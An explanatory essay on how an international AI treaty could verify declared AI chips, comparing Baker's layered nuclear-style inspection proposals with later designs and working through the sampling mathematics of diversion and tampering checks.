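# Detecting undeclared AI chips under a treaty: the layers of verification and how strong each one is

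## What inspectors would have to find

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running large AI models, and data centers hold thousands of them. Several researchers have drafted international treaties that would limit how far states and companies may develop these models, and the drafts rely heavily on controlling the chips. A state that joined would declare its chips by reporting them to an international body. It could cheat by making chips in secret, moving declared ones out of sight, or altering them so that they no longer work as the treaty requires. Verification means checking whether it has done any of these things. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) contains the most detailed sketch of how this could work for chips. Its appendix adapts the methods of nuclear inspectors and describes the result as a possible implementation, not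 a policy suggestion.

No such treaty exists. The "superintelligence" dialogue between the United States and China is for exchanging testing methods and warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November 2026, their presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions, but neither government explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that week that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

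### Why the proposals count chips

Training a large model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run, so inspectors can partly enforce a cap on the total by keeping track of the chips. Algorithms and data, the other ingredients of AI, are harder to control because anyone can copy them onto a drive and carry them out of a building.

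AI chips also come from very few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could covertly build an advanced fab, or chip factory, today because it is too large and complex. An authority with access to these firms could follow nearly every new chip from the time it is made.

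The most capable models need thousands of chips working together, and a cluster of that size is easier to find because it is an industrial installation that draws power and needs cooling. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, compares AI clusters with two older cases that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied together. Missile silos are big, fixed and easy to tell apart from other things. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and is part of a legitimate industry. AI clusters fall somewhere between, since they are fairly visible, but the same machines may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. Inspectors who find a hall full of AI chips would therefore have to establish whether the state has reported it and whether the chips are what the state claims, because the hall's existence alone doesn't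 show a violation.

### Three duties and two questions

Baker's hypothetical treaty turns this into three duties for every member state:

- It must ensure that cutting-edge AI chips on its territory always keep certain design features, including a unique identifier.
- It must report the existence, location, technical specifications and identifier of each of these chips, and of the machines that make them, and keep the reports up to date.
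- It must keep chips of data-center quality in permitted kinds of place: production facilities, data centers, storage facilities, "elimination facilities" that destroy old chips, or transit between these for a limited time.

The identifier links each entry in the register to a physical chip, so an inspector can pick a number from the register and ask to see that chip. The other features depend on what the treaty is for. Baker has in mind on-chip mechanisms that help show what the chip has been used for, similar to those Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, but leaves the details open. States must report chip-making machines because an unreported machine could make chips that are never registered. The rule on places reduces the number of sites that inspectors have to visit. Baker acknowledges that this rule is incomplete, because individuals own ordinary commercial chips and a treaty would need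 extra rules to allow this without creating a loophole.

Under these duties, inspectors would have to find out whether many AI chips are in use at undeclared places, and whether many of the chips at declared places lack the features they should have. A chip is undeclared if it is not where the state's reports place it, and inspectors cannot check anything about it until they find it. If a chip is where the reports place it, inspectors can reach it and rely on its built-in features unless somebody has tampered with them.

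Even if the answer to both questions is no, a state could still be breaking its word by running forbidden work on intact chips in a known building. The features themselves, together with other checks on how chips are used, are meant to catch this. Baker therefore describes accounts of chips as helpful but not sufficient.

Both questions contain the word "many", which the appendix never defines. Some threshold is necessary because, with about 20 million frontier AI chips in the world, some will always be lost or wrongly recorded, and one stray chip isn't dangerous. Baker notes in a footnote that the limit in each question has to be lower than the limit for the treaty as a whole. Suppose that 10,000 uncontrolled chips would be dangerous and inspectors design each check to detect 10,000. A state could then hide 6,000 chips, tamper with another 6,000, and pass both checks with 12,000 uncontrolled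 chips. Setting each limit at 5,000 would prevent this.

### What a detection probability means

The usual measure of a verification system is its detection probability, the chance that inspectors notice a violation of a given size within a given time. Baker tentatively rates several parts of the proposed system as "highly reliable", which he defines as at least a 90% chance of detecting each attempted violation. That percentage is meaningful only if the size of the violation and the deadline for detecting it are also specified.

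The smaller a violation is, the more chips inspectors must examine to have the same chance of catching it. Baker works this out for a future world with 2.5 billion AI chips, where inspectors examine a random sample. To have a 90% chance of catching a violation that involves 100,000 chips, they must examine about 58,000 chips a year. For a violation of 10,000 chips, they must examine about 580,000. If they examined only 58,000, they would have about a 21% chance of catching the smaller violation.

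The deadline matters just as much. A search with a 17.5% chance of finding a hidden data center in each month it operates has a 90% chance of finding it within a year, but only a 32% chance within two months. Google trained PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, in two months. A state that needs its secret cluster for only one training run may have finished, and copied the result elsewhere, long before the year ends. An annual detection probability is therefore useful only against violations that take about a year to achieve their purpose.

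A system can also detect more violations by accepting more false alarms, which are signals of a violation where none has occurred. Inspectors who treated every warehouse with a large electricity bill as a secret data center would miss few real ones, but no government would tolerate this for long. How much doubt to accept is ultimately a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. Each number was a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept and, as the essay in War on the Rocks points out, did not come from seismology. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

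### How many chips make a serious violation

In a rough calculation of inspection costs, Baker assumes 10,000 to 100,000 chips used for a year. The only support he gives for this range is PaLM, which took 6,000 chips about two months to train. That is about 1,000 chip-years, so his range is 10 to 100 times what PaLM used.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25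 gigabits per second, or work on a job together. Two servers with eight H100s each would be just within the limit, and a third in the same building would put the cluster over it. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit high enough that ordinary people would not exceed it, and low enough that nobody could easily assemble a large training run from many small clusters.

Baker's figure describes a violation serious enough that inspectors must not miss it, while monitoring begins at the 16-chip threshold. Exceeding that threshold by one chip would breach the agreement but wouldn't bring anyone close to a dangerous model.

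A fairer comparison uses the draft's limits on training, which would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. (The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴.) The times below assume that chips in training reach half their rated speed, as Scher and colleagues do when they estimate the cost of training runs. Sixteen H100s would need four years to reach the prohibited level, which is why the draft can leave them alone. They would reach the lower level in about two weeks, so the 16-chip threshold does not by itself stop small unapproved runs. A hidden cluster of 64 H100s would reach the prohibited level in a year, and 10,000 would reach it in a little over two days.

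Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the equivalent of Baker's "10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year" is somewhere near 64 chips for a year. That is more than 150 times smaller than the low end of his range and more than 1,500 times smaller than the high end. A system that reliably finds 10,000 hidden chips could therefore be good enough for the treaty Baker had in mind but nearly useless for this draft.

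Other proposals fall between these extremes. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits these proposals set, some of which apply to the speed of computation. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) and impose a ban above 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100s). Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets both limits ten times higher. The limits differ mostly because people disagree about which models are dangerous, and nobody knows that precisely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and give it as their reason for choosing a low limit.

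### Why the number shrinks

Any limit a treaty starts with will soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to a given level by a factor of three each year. The cluster that inspectors must be able to find shrinks at the same rate. If the low end of Baker's range, 10,000 chips, was right in 2023, the figure would have fallen to about 1,100 by 2025 and 370 by 2026, before counting any improvement in the chips. That is an extrapolation from an average, and progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which is about two years of ordinary progress at once. Treaty members would have time to lower their limits in response to a steady decline, but might not after a jump like that.

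Better hardware doesn't change the number of H100-equivalents a given run needs, but fewer physical chips supply them, in a smaller building. Writing the limit in H100-equivalents rather than as "10,000 chips" therefore keeps it from going out of date with each new generation, but inspectors still have to look for smaller facilities. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 server already exceeds the 16-chip line. Koopmanschap and Barten add that newer training methods need less communication between chips, so a state could spread one run over several modest sites. They expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first part of verification to fail as the limit comes down.

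However, leading developers have been using four to five times more computation each year, according to another estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The number of hidden chips that should worry a government may therefore grow along with the largest training runs if it fears a rival pulling ahead of everyone else, but the number falls if it fears any model above a fixed level of ability. A treaty that froze the size of the largest runs would stop the growth, but the decline would continue.

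Baker proposes to keep updating the limit so that it continues to cover high-risk development. Scher and colleagues doubt that this can go on indefinitely, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training algorithms. Inspectors would have to look for that research as well, and it can't be tracked by serial number as chips can.

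## The proposed system and the routes it covers

Baker's appendix divides the search for undeclared chips into two tasks. Inspectors can try to show that they would have noticed any secret production of chips or removal of chips from the declared system. They can also look for undeclared chips in the places where a state might store or run them. A state that wants a hidden cluster has to evade both sets of checks, since it must obtain the chips and then keep them somewhere.

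The table lists the eight routes in the appendix and the measures against each. The first six are ways to hide chips from inspectors, and the last two are ways to keep them hidden. The table leaves out human sources (whistleblowers, informants, spies and interviewed staff) because they could expose any of the eight routes.

| Route | What the state does | Measures meant to catch it |
|---|---|---|
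| Under-reported output | Declares its chip-making machines but reports fewer chips than they make | In-line instruments on the machines or their power supply; records of the fab's purchases of materials; portal monitoring for chips going out |
| Undeclared machines in a declared fab | Runs extra machines that are missing from its reports | Undeclared-item inspections; design information verification; records of purchases of materials and machines; portal monitoring for chips going out and machines or parts coming in |
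| Secret fab | Builds a whole chip factory without declaring it | National technical means, such as satellites; sales records of companies that supply fabs; challenge inspections |
| Diversion from a data center or store | Removes registered chips from their declared location | Diversion checks; video cameras |
| Diversion in transit | Takes chips on the way between declared sites | Video cameras throughout the journey; GPS devices and security on vehicles; diversion checks at declared sites |
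| Faked destruction | Reports melting down chips or machines but keeps them | Elimination inspections, with unattended surveillance equipment; alternatively, a compulsory storage period before destruction |
| Undeclared data center | Keeps or runs chips in a building that it has not declared as a data center | National technical means; records of purchases of data-center equipment; challenge inspections; at declared chip stores, design information verification and undeclared-item inspections |
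| Chips hidden inside a declared data center | Keeps unregistered chips in server rooms, other areas or secret rooms, or moves them during an inspection | Undeclared-item inspections; design information verification; cameras and sound sensors; satellites that could spot construction; checks at exits |

### How the measures work

All the measures start from accountancy, the declared records of chips and chip-making machines. These records are useful even when a state lies in them. If a state has to report the number of chips at every site, a single visit can expose a false count, whereas disproving a national total would require outsiders to find most of the state's sites.

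Inspectors could check a fab for hidden output in three ways. Instruments on the production line would record how much the machines produce, and inspectors would compare this with the reported output. Purchase records would show whether the fab buys more material than the reported output needs. Portal monitoring, the continuous checking of whatever enters and leaves a site, would catch unreported shipments. Baker's cost estimate assumes that inspectors can measure production without interrupting it, for example by monitoring what goes into and comes out of the machines. He warns that costs could be much higher if they can't.

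Portal monitoring comes from arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which used it at three missile assembly plants. Thirty monitors lived and worked near the plants but did not go inside. They watched the perimeter to make sure anything large enough to hold a banned missile left only through a few designated gates. At the gates, they inspected each such object by eye, measured or weighed it, and X-rayed it if necessary. The job was manageable because monitors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile. A chip fits in a coat pocket, so monitors at a fab would have to search people and bags as well as trucks, or accept that they would catch only bulk shipments. The method is better suited to keeping out undeclared chip-making machines, because they are bulky.

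Design information verification means checking a building against its declared plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, does this during and after construction. Its inspectors look around, measure rooms, study satellite images and sometimes use equipment that can detect altered rooms or underground spaces nearby. Under an AI chip treaty, inspectors would look for secret rooms containing extra machines in a fab or extra chips in a data center. Baker suggests adding simple video and audio equipment to detect construction between visits. The plans could also state what each room is for, so servers in a room declared as an office would by themselves be a discrepancy.

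Two kinds of inspection compare physical chips with the register. In a diversion check, inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask the operator to show them those chips. This reveals missing chips but not extra ones. A state could keep 500 unregistered chips in the same hall and pass every diversion check, as long as all the registered chips were there too. In an undeclared-item inspection, inspectors start from the building rather than the register. They count the chips in the server rooms, read the serial numbers of some of them, and search areas that supposedly contain no chips. They also monitor the exits so that the operator cannot move extra chips between rooms ahead of the search.

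An operator could evade a diversion check by claiming that it had just shipped a missing chip elsewhere. Baker therefore suggests that each site hold chips for a minimum time before shipping them on. He also suggests making many visits random and short-notice, so that a state has less time to remove evidence.

Old chips leave the register when a state destroys them, so a state could keep chips by faking their destruction. To prevent this, inspectors watch an agreed destruction procedure in an elimination inspection, and surveillance equipment keeps recording when they are away. The alternative is to store old chips until they are unusable or obsolete. That may work for a treaty concerned with the most advanced models, for which older chips are too slow. But under a fixed limit like the one Scher and colleagues propose, old chips still count toward the limit, and 64 chips with a quarter of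 an H100's speed add up to 16 H100-equivalents. A stored chip could even become more useful over time if better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model needs.

To find secret fabs and data centers, inspectors first need to know where to look. A state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and signals interception (called national technical means), can point to a suspicious building, as can the sales records of companies that supply fabs or data centers. These clues are often ambiguous, so inspectors would follow up with a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site, declared or not. Baker compares the nuclear version of this search to pooled medical testing, in which a cheap test on many people shows whom to examine with a better one.

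The rule that data-center chips must stay in permitted kinds of places makes a challenge inspection more decisive. If inspectors found thousands of these chips in an ordinary warehouse, the chips' presence there would be a breach, so inspectors would not need to work out what the state was using them for.

Tampering needs separate measures, because an altered chip can still be where it is registered. Inspectors would choose chips at random by serial number, and the operator would give them access to check whether the required features are intact. These checks would take place soon after production as well as later, since a fab could leave the features out from the start. Baker considers inspecting the chip-making machines for this purpose, but thinks it might be much harder technically, more disruptive and more threatening to trade secrets. Cameras in data centers, storage sites and vehicles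 might also record somebody altering the chips.

### Counting the layers

A layer is a measure, or a set of measures, that could reveal a violation even if the others failed. Baker counts at least five layers against hidden chips: at least two for each way of obtaining chips, at least two more for each way of storing and using them, and human sources. If a state took chips from a declared data center and ran them in a secret one, diversion checks and cameras could catch the removal, satellites and equipment sales could lead inspectors to the secret building, and an employee could report the whole scheme.

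The count works for each row of the table, but some of the layers are less separate than others. Challenge inspections add little to the count because inspectors would need a clue from another measure to know where to go. A state that built a secret fab to supply a secret data center would still face five layers, but two would rely on satellites and another two on sales records, so those four layers would give inspectors two chances to use each of two methods. The appendix lists counting chips and reading their serial numbers as ways to detect unregistered chips in a declared server room, but the same people would probably do both on the same visit.

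Baker counts three layers against chip tampering: tampering checks, cameras and human sources. Fewer layers apply to this route because an altered chip need not change anything outside the building. Satellites, purchase records and searches for secret rooms would not reveal the alteration.

Baker judges that some of these layers could achieve at least a 90% chance of detecting each attempted violation. For hidden chips he names one such layer, which combines in-line instruments, the methods for finding undeclared machines, diversion checks, and a storage period before destruction. He has to combine them because they cover different routes. Instruments catch under-reported output but not stolen chips, and diversion checks do the reverse. A state would choose the route it thought least likely to be detected, so the combination reaches 90% only if each part does so on its own route. Baker doesn't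 say so, but the methods for finding undeclared machines would also have to include methods for detecting secret fabs, because nothing else in the combination covers that route.

The 90% layer for tampering adds tampering checks to that whole combination. Inspectors need both because they can examine only the chips they find, and a state could move chips to a secret site and alter them there.

Baker gives the remaining layers only "a significant chance of detecting violations". They include cameras, human sources and the entire search for hidden data centers. The claim of five layers therefore rests on one layer that he rates at 90% and at least four whose strength he does not estimate.

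Even the 90% is a judgement about what inspectors could achieve. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material and chooses how many items to measure accordingly. Chip inspectors could decide how many chips to sample for diversion and tampering in the same way, provided that examining a chip reliably shows whether it is the right one and whether it is intact. Baker offers no similar calculation for in-line instruments or for finding undeclared machines. He also doesn't specify how inspectors would recognise an altered chip, and he says researchers still have to develop secure, affordable ways of checking hardware.

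### Whether the list of routes is complete

The count of five layers is meaningful only if the table includes every route a state could use, and Baker argues that it does. A chip at an undeclared place was made either secretly or openly. If it was made openly, the state had to report where it was, so somebody must later have moved it from a declared place. Secret production is impossible if the state has truthfully reported every site with chip-making machines, every machine there, and how many chips they make. Chips cannot go missing if nobody removes them from the places where the treaty allows them. The first six rows of the table are meant to cover the ways these conditions could fail.

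The reasoning is valid only if every chip started out in the register and every chipmaker follows the treaty's rules. Neither would be true when a treaty began. The roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that already exist have never been at a "declared" place, because nobody has had to declare them. A state could leave some of them out of its first report without making, moving or destroying anything. Diversion checks would never select those chips, because inspectors draw their samples from the register. Instruments and portal monitors at fabs would arrive too late to detect them. Only three of the five layers would remain, not including the one that Baker rates at 90%: the measures against hidden data centers, the measures against hidden rooms, and human sources.

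Chips from countries outside the treaty cause the same difficulty. A factory there could make them openly, and a member state could smuggle them in without their appearing in the register. The member state could also rent computing power from chips that stay abroad, which a search of its own territory would not find.

The treaty's definition of an AI chip could also leave some chips unmonitored. Baker does not specify exactly which types inspectors should monitor. If the definition covers only the fastest processors, a state could build a cluster from many slightly slower ones without making a false declaration.

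A smaller gap is that the appendix's overview of sites lists fabs, data centers and stores, but not the plants that do further work on chips after they leave the fab and before they go to data centers. Inspectors could close this gap by extending the fab measures to these plants.

A state might also take some chips by each route. If 10,000 uncontrolled chips would be dangerous, inspectors might allot half of that number to tampering and divide the other 5,000 evenly among the six ways of obtaining hidden chips. They would then have to be able to detect about 830 chips on each route, rather than 10,000.

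Baker chose methods with close nuclear precedents because their history gives some idea of what governments will accept. He says that this is not enough for an overall recommendation. He aims to show that reliable verification could be done mostly with such methods.

Baker also acknowledges that detecting a violation doesn't always reveal who committed it. If 5,000 chips disappeared from a data center, the government could blame thieves or the company that owned the building. He would therefore add security requirements throughout the supply chain to make it hard to steal chips unnoticed. Investigators could then trace missing chips to a particular building or vehicle, and from there to its owner and the state where it was located.

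### From searching buildings to following chips

Later designs rely less on searches for secret buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) catalogues "building blocks" for verification and roughly estimates how feasible each is and how soon it could be ready. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could too easily build a secret data center or hide AI chips among other computers. They think searching for data centers might be effective if only those with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered. Baker's range for a serious violation starts at 10,000 chips, so on their view this part of his system would be weak against many of the violations he wants to catch.

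Chips are easier to track than data centers because they are made in fewer places. There are tens of thousands of data centers, only a small fraction of which are likely to hold AI chips, whereas Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs that make cutting-edge AI chips. Their simpler version of tracking resembles Baker's and combines a register, inspections of random samples, cameras and perimeter controls. They rate the register as highly feasible within a year but expect that locating existing chips could be quite difficult at first.

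Their other version would have chips report their own locations, for example by timing signals to servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart think today's chips are probably not secure enough for this, because a capable state might extract the cryptographic key that identifies a chip and use it to impersonate that chip with another. Designing better chips would take at least two years. A secure processor, sealed with an existing chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. But technicians would need access to the existing chips to fit these devices, so a state could still keep undeclared chips.

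### What a layer means in the six-layer design

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers, but it defines a layer differently, so the number cannot be compared with the earlier five. The aim is to check that all large-scale AI work, meaning work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, follows the rules. Inspectors must confirm that declarations of chip use are accurate, that the declared uses are allowed, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden clusters. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms, one for each of these four tasks, so a single layer could in principle verify the whole agreement.

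| Layer | How it checks declared work | How it deals with hidden clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of what they have done | Tamper-proof chips refuse to run forbidden work |
| Network taps | Separate devices record a sample of the data passing between chips | Chain-of-custody checks, or tamper-proof servers that refuse forbidden work |
| Analog sensors | Separate devices measure power use and other physical signs of activity | Whichever of those two methods the network-tap layer does not use |
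| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | The same |
| Interviews | Staff reveal violations, perhaps by accident | The same |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | The same |

In the chain-of-custody checks, inspectors would verify the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. This extends the diversion checks of the 2023 system. Human sources made up one layer of that system and supply three layers of the new one. Cameras, design information verification, satellite images and inspections of suspect sites become "supplementary", because Baker and colleagues consider such mechanisms too limited or too easy to evade. For example, satellites and inspectors would struggle to find an underwater data center or a training run spread over many small clusters. These measures can still make other layers more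 effective. A state that built under water to evade them might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of it, and an employee of that company might report the project.

Under the 2025 definition, most of the 2023 system's five layers would not qualify, because they check only where chips are and not what they do. Human sources come closest to qualifying, because an informant can report either kind of violation.

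The newer design has six mechanisms for detecting hidden clusters, but two of them depend on tamper-proof chips or servers that nobody has yet shown to be secure against a determined state. Those two would also work only on equipment with this protection, so inspectors would first have to control the fabs and deal with older clusters. For a treaty signed soon, that leaves chain-of-custody checks and three kinds of human source. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips would also be a challenge for chain-of-custody checks, although inspectors might be able to establish the locations and owners of many of them retroactively.

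A state needs to get past the checks on only one of the four tasks, so Baker and colleagues treat the whole system as being about as strong as its weakest task. Extra monitoring inside known data centers would therefore do little against a state whose best option is a hidden data center.

The 2025 design also goes further on attribution. A host government or cloud provider should normally notice a violation on its territory or its machines before foreign inspectors do. If it had a duty to report violations, its silence would suggest it was involved.

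### Gathering the chips into monitored sites

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues makes finding old chips a central task. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would search for them using supply-chain records, compulsory reports, electricity consumption, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips can't be ignored even if new ones soon far outnumber them. The danger depends on how many unmonitored chips a state has, and making more monitored chips doesn't reduce that number. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

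The draft would then bring the chips together in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to them. Inspectors could concentrate their cameras and visits on fewer sites than under Baker's treaty, which would allow chips in any declared data center. Any cluster above the 16-chip limit outside the monitored facilities would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely.

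Gathering chips at monitored sites does not stop a government from openly seizing a site and starting a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to keep existing AI services running. They estimate that if states dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries much longer to respond. The draft originated at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* (2026) presents it as only one example of a possible agreement.

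The draft's research limits also depend on finding hidden chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers checking monitored chips for forbidden new algorithms. These checks could keep the algorithms out of the largest data centers, which inspectors would very probably know about, but could not prevent a state from developing an algorithm in a small secret data center and using it there.

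### Coverage and performance

A design study can test coverage, meaning whether each way of cheating would meet at least one measure that might reveal it, and can find gaps, such as chips that a state never declared. A diagram of the system cannot establish performance, which is how often a measure works against people trying to defeat it. For example, the table lists "video cameras" but doesn't show how often a camera would detect somebody replacing a chip with a fake.

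Baker and colleagues tried to anticipate such deception by reviewing earlier research, interviewing 18 experts and looking for ways around each mechanism. They outlined a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But they say many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and they call for pilot programmes and specialist teams to try to break them.

Estimates of feasibility have the same limitation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as "currently deployable", although they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. This rating means that inspectors could start visiting data centers now, but it doesn't imply that they would catch nine violations out of ten. The same survey describes a scale that Miles Brundage and colleagues developed for the level of assurance an AI audit provides. The top level combines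 short-notice inspections with destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception, and they consider it not yet feasible.

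## The mathematics of inspections and of combined layers

Diversion checks and tampering checks both begin with the register of declared chips. Inspectors can't examine every chip, so they examine a random sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. Elementary probability shows how large the sample must be, and why a check that is likely to detect a violation involving 10,000 chips can have almost no chance of detecting one involving 16.

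### How inspectors would check a chip

A diversion check could go like this:

1. Inspectors draw serial numbers at random from the register.
2. The operator hands over its inventory, a map of its racks, and its shipping and receiving logs.
3. On arrival, inspectors announce the numbers they have drawn, and the operator takes them to those chips.
4. Inspectors compare each chip's serial number with the register and make sure the chip is genuine.
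5. If a chip is missing, they ask for an explanation and check it against the logs.

An operator that could predict the sample would only have to keep those chips in place. If inspectors chose freely, the host government might worry that they would pick the chips closest to its secrets. *Unpredictable Sampling*, from the US standards institute NIST, raises this problem for quality control in general, where somebody has to supply the random numbers. One solution is for each side to commit to a secret number before both reveal them. The combined number determines the sample, so neither side controls it.

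The paperwork in the second step comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which describes similar visits for enforcing US export controls. The paper also recommends that companies name in advance the people who will meet the inspectors. It recommends that inspectors test that the equipment works and look for altered labels, because smugglers in one case allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers. A serial number burned into the chip is harder to copy than one on a sticker.

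The minimum holding period that Baker suggests limits the excuse that a missing chip has just left for another site. If the period were 60 days and a chip had arrived 20 days ago, the operator could not use that excuse. The operator could use it after 60 days, so it should also have to report each departure before it learns which chips the inspectors want to see.

Inspectors could also have owners mail chips to them. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Center for a New American Security, 2023) proposed this for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Every two weeks, BIS would draw serial numbers and tell the owners to mail those chips to one of 30 US trade offices around the world. Staff would check the serial number, look for signs of tampering, and return the chip within a day or two. The deadline would be too short for an owner to retrieve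 a chip from China or Russia. This is a good test for smuggling across borders, but a treaty would also have to deal with states that hide chips on their own territory. Such a state could take a chip out of a secret building and mail it the same afternoon. On-site checks have the same weakness if the operator gets a day's warning.

A tampering check uses the same kind of draw, but the examination takes longer. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one for chips whose built-in software occasionally records a fingerprint of the model they are training. The inspector confirms the serial number, reads the stored fingerprints, and checks that nobody has interfered with the recording mechanism. The fingerprints must match the training records the owner submitted. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centers could remove the storage drives and send the servers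 to a neutral site. Shavit expects most attacks on the hardware to leave physical damage that is almost impossible to hide, but testing this requires laboratory work rather than calculation.

### How many chips to examine

Suppose the register lists N chips, and M of them are missing or altered. If inspectors draw one chip at random, the chance that it is compliant is 1 − M/N. The chance that all n chips in a sample are compliant is (1 − M/N)ⁿ, and in that case inspectors notice nothing. If they want to detect the violation with probability p, they need (1 − M/N)ⁿ to equal 1 − p. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size:

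n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

An estimate based on production data puts the world's stock at about 20.2 million AI chips. If all of them were on the register, a 90% chance of detection would require these samples:

| Missing or altered chips (M) | Chips to examine (n) | Share of the register |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 464 | 1 in 43,500 |
| 10,000 | 4,650 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 64 | 727,000 | 1 in 28 |
| 16 | 2.9 million | 1 in 7 |

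For a 90% chance of detection, n is close to 2.3 × N/M, so halving the size of the violation doubles the number of examinations needed. Greater confidence requires much less extra work. For a 99% chance of detecting a violation of 10,000 chips, inspectors would need about 9,300 examinations, only twice as many as for 90%.

The formula lets the same chip be drawn twice, which real inspectors would avoid. This makes almost no difference for small samples. For 16 chips, drawing without repeats lowers the figure from 2.9 million to 2.7 million.

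*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random auditing "would probably be enough to catch evidence of diversion", because a data center for frontier training needs so many chips. The table supports this for a diversion of 10,000 chips. But 64 H100s could break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues within a year, and to catch a diversion that small, inspectors would have to examine one chip in every 28.

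Each sample size in the table covers a single deadline. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips within two months must examine 4,650 chips every two months, or about 28,000 a year. CNAS used the same formula for a stock of one million exported chips and a violation involving 10,000 of them. It calculated 229 inspections and doubled that to about 460 a year, so that BIS would have 90% confidence of detecting the violation within any six months.

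### When an examination misses something

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a non-compliant chip when they see one. If they recognise an altered chip only with probability d, the chance that one random draw exposes the violation falls from M/N to d × M/N, and the sample grows:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − dM/N)

If 10,000 chips have been altered, an examiner who recognizes every altered chip needs about 4,650 examinations to detect the tampering. One who misses half of the altered chips needs about 9,300, and one who misses nine out of ten needs about 46,500. Inspectors can therefore make up for a mediocre test by examining more chips, provided that the test's errors are independent from chip to chip.

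The chances of missing each altered chip may well not be independent, because a state would probably alter all its chips in the same way, after practising on spare ones. If there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' equipment can't detect that method at all, their overall chance of detection can't exceed 50%, even if they examine every chip. A published error rate of 50% could describe either independent errors on each chip or a 50% chance of missing them all, and a larger sample would help only if the errors were independent.

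Inspectors must also account for honest mistakes. Suppose one entry in every 1,000 on the register is wrong because a clerk mistyped a number or somebody threw away a broken chip without reporting it. A sample of 4,650 would then contain about five discrepancies even if nobody had cheated. A violation involving 10,000 chips would add only two or three on average. If inspectors raised an alarm only when they found eight or more discrepancies, they would raise a false alarm in about 10% of rounds but detect the violation only 39% of the time. To reach the stated 90% detection rate, they must find the cause of every discrepancy. Five or seven investigations per round are manageable, but a sample of 2.9 million would require about 2,900.

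### Sampling for forbidden training runs

Shavit derived a fuller version of the formula for a treaty that restricts training runs. He replaces M with H/(aT), the number of chips a forbidden run needs, where H is the run's total computation, a is the computation one chip can do in a day, and T is the run's length in days. He also multiplies M/N by the chance that a chip used in the run has recorded at least one fingerprint of it. If chips record a fingerprint every ten days on average and inspectors visit monthly, that chance is 95%. It has the same effect as d above and makes the sample about 5% larger.

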